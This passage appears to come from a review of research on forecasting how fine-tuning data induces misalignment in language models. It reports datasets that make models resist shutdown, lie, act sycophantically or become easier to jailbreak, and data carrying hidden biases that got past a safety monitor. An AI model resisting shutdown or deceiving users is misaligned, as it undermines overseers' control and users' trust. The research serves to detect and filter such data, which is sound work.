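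To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 looked at examples from 64 of the datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each dataset they saw. They could read all 150 examples in a dataset and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

Most datasets caused several behaviours, so the team scored the answers in two ways:

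| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was selected for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance by either measure. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but its 86% overstates how well it predicted the effects of each dataset. When it didn't name the behaviour a dataset was selected for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the 64 datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers' 63% without reading any data. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on these datasets makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, instead of giving a standard disclaimer.

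The 57% is a better measure of whether GPT-5.6 Sol could identify a specific effect, but it isn't an estimate for the whole collection. The team chose the 64 datasets so that equal numbers had been identified by none, one, two or all three versions of GPT-5.6, so the three versions' average accuracy on this sample had to be about 50%. The comparison with the researchers is still informative because they judged the same datasets.

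An auditor wouldn't normally have a list of eight possible behaviours. In a harder test on the whole collection, Claude Opus 4.8 had no options to choose from and could name up to four likely side effects of each dataset. Its best guess fully matched the behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, none of its guesses matched even partly.

Even someone who understood the training data perfectly might not be able to predict every outcome. Ye and colleagues retrained the same small model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, and only 66% of the datasets again met that version's criterion for causing the intended behaviour. Many of the original effects were weak, so a small change between training runs could move them below the threshold.

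### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Ye and colleagues cite a commercial example in which a business-skills dataset made the language model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial AI agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" in Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

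This supports the general claim but is less specific than Ye and colleagues' version. Anthropic refers to training without naming a particular dataset, and doesn't separate the effect of learning business skills from that of learning to deal with adversarial agents. The word "contributed" also allows for other causes.

Removing the business training seems to have weakened the model's business skills. In a simulation where models run a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misaligned behaviour, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

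### Forecasting whether a failure will occur

The researchers in the Berkeley study knew that every dataset had a side effect and only had to identify it. A developer deciding whether to use a dataset also needs to know whether it will cause a problem.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used over 5,000 questions to test forecasts of a model's behaviour from its training data. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will noticeably increase the failure.

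To find the answers, the researchers gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, before and after training them. One option in each question was misaligned. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless data would typically cause.

The final test paired the five most capable models with datasets that the forecasting methods hadn't been trained on. The failure emerged in about 22% of the 426 combinations. Leading language models were given a description of the task and 100 training examples, and their forecasts had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. When each model forecast its own behaviour, the AUC was 0.448, so the models showed no sign of special insight into how training would change them.

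Chen and colleagues did better by combining four pieces of information in a regression:

- how often the failure had emerged in other training runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages the failure, as scored by a language model
- the dataset's highest such score for any of the failures
- how often the model chose the misaligned options before training

Another language model first searched the dataset and wrote a report on its harmful patterns, and the scoring model used this report. The combined forecast had an AUC of 0.801.

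The regression's probabilities were also fairly accurate. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The regression scored 0.134, while a forecaster who always answered 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four pieces of information without the regression, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%.

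The regression relied almost entirely on the dataset's highest score for any failure, so it mostly measured how strongly the data encouraged some kind of misbehaviour, and much less whether they encouraged the particular failure in the question. The choice of dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model.

This need not conflict with subliminal learning, where the choice of model can decide whether training has any effect. Many of the harmful datasets in this test contain recognisable bad behaviour, such as sycophantic business advice, even though the examples had got past an automated safety monitor. The forecaster has to judge how far that behaviour will spread. The lists of numbers used in subliminal learning give a reader much less evidence.

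Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from training data. On 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, this gave the smallest increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers for all four models, with a tie for one. But the results were mixed when they compared it with deleting the same number of examples at random.

The benefit of filtering was also unclear in conversations. An automated audit of GPT-4.1 found that its misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full data. The difference was within the margin of error. The forecasts were designed to predict multiple-choice answers, and a model's choice among four options may not match how it behaves in a long conversation.

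### Simulating training with the model's activations

The methods above rely on a person or a language model to read the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead measure how the model that someone plans to train responds to them. They call the forecasting task Data2Behavior, and their method has three steps:

1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record its activations at the last word or part of a word.
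2. Average these activations over the dataset.
3. Add the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it answers test questions.

If a(x) is the list of activations for input x, and the dataset has n examples, then

h = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ)

and the altered activations for a test question q are

a(q) + α × h

where α is the strength. Wang and colleagues do this in every layer of the model. The idea is that if the examples share a hidden signal, the average will preserve it while their individual differences mostly cancel out. The altered model's answers then serve as a forecast of how the model would answer after training.

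They tested the method on datasets designed to make a model favour pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had removed any examples that seemed connected to these subjects. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data detected the biases. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Forecast |
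|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The method also predicted a rise for Reagan, but its forecast of 22% was far too low, since the model named Reagan almost every time. It predicted the wrong direction for New York.

Training on ordinary data lowered the rate even further than the New York dataset did, from 75.8% to 0.8%, which explains part of the New York result. Fine-tuning in general seems to have removed this preference. Compared with ordinary data, the New York dataset slightly raised the rate, to 3.4%. A forecast that starts from the model before fine-tuning can miss such general effects, so a second forecast for ordinary data would be a useful comparison.

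The choice of strength is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which strength to use. For Reagan, a forecast based on 32 examples was 18.8% at a strength of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3. At high strengths, the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense.

A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so if the "best" result was the one with the highest rate, the forecast could never be lower than the starting rate. In that case, the method couldn't have predicted the fall for New York, and its three correct forecasts of a rise would be weaker evidence than they appear.

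The paper also treats changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varies between models and tasks. This makes it hard to judge how often the method would wrongly flag ordinary data.

The forecasts were less useful for comparing the safety of different datasets. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of a set of adversarial prompts. The next table shows this percentage after training on each of four datasets.

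| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include safety topics | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| Secure code | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The method correctly predicted an increase in every case. However, a developer who used the forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have picked the insecure code, although the instructions with safety topics were the safest. Secure code also did slightly more damage than insecure code, which someone reading the two datasets would not expect.

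The method's main advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, a forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, while training took about 2,500 seconds for the panda data and 1,700 for New York. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually keep private, so Chen and colleagues couldn't use it on many of the models in their test.

The test datasets also contained only examples that carried the bias. If only a tenth of the examples carried it, averaging would shrink its contribution to about a tenth, and the method might miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder.

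### Scoring examples along trait directions

Scoring each example separately would avoid this dilution. In 2025 researchers introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues list them among the tools that people can adapt to screen training data. The simplest way to score an example is the method Pahde and colleagues used to find skin photographs containing rulers, but using the trait's direction instead of the ruler's. A developer could inspect the highest-scoring examples before training, or compare the average scores of two datasets.

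The direction comes from the model the developer plans to train, so the same example can get different scores for different models. This helps when an example's effect depends on the model. But the developer has to choose the traits in advance, so a screen for sycophancy could miss a dataset that makes a model dishonest.

Such a screen works only if a direction remains meaningful during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers extracted directions for four traits at different stages of a model's initial training, and even the early directions could steer the finished model's behaviour. But steering shows only that adding a direction to the activations changes the model's outputs, not that training on high-scoring examples would push the model the same way.

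In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. Like Movva and colleagues, they use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and they treat each concept as something the model might learn. They applied this method to Dolci, a public dataset of preferred and rejected responses. A model trained on it became easier to *jailbreak* (get around its safety training with specially designed prompts). This is a useful warning about a widely used dataset, but one confirmed concern doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

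In a more controlled experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5% of the training prompts. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, acquired the traits. The researchers then tried several ways to prevent this, one of which subtracts a trait's score from the reward that the model receives during training:

new reward = original reward − λ × trait score

Here λ sets the size of the correction. The correction substantially reduced the planted traits, as did steering the model's activations during training. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits, which don't depend on a few particular words.

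The reward correction suggests that the trait scores captured something the model was learning from the data, because subtracting an unrelated score probably wouldn't suppress the right trait. However, the researchers knew which traits they had planted and built a separate set of examples to find each trait's direction.
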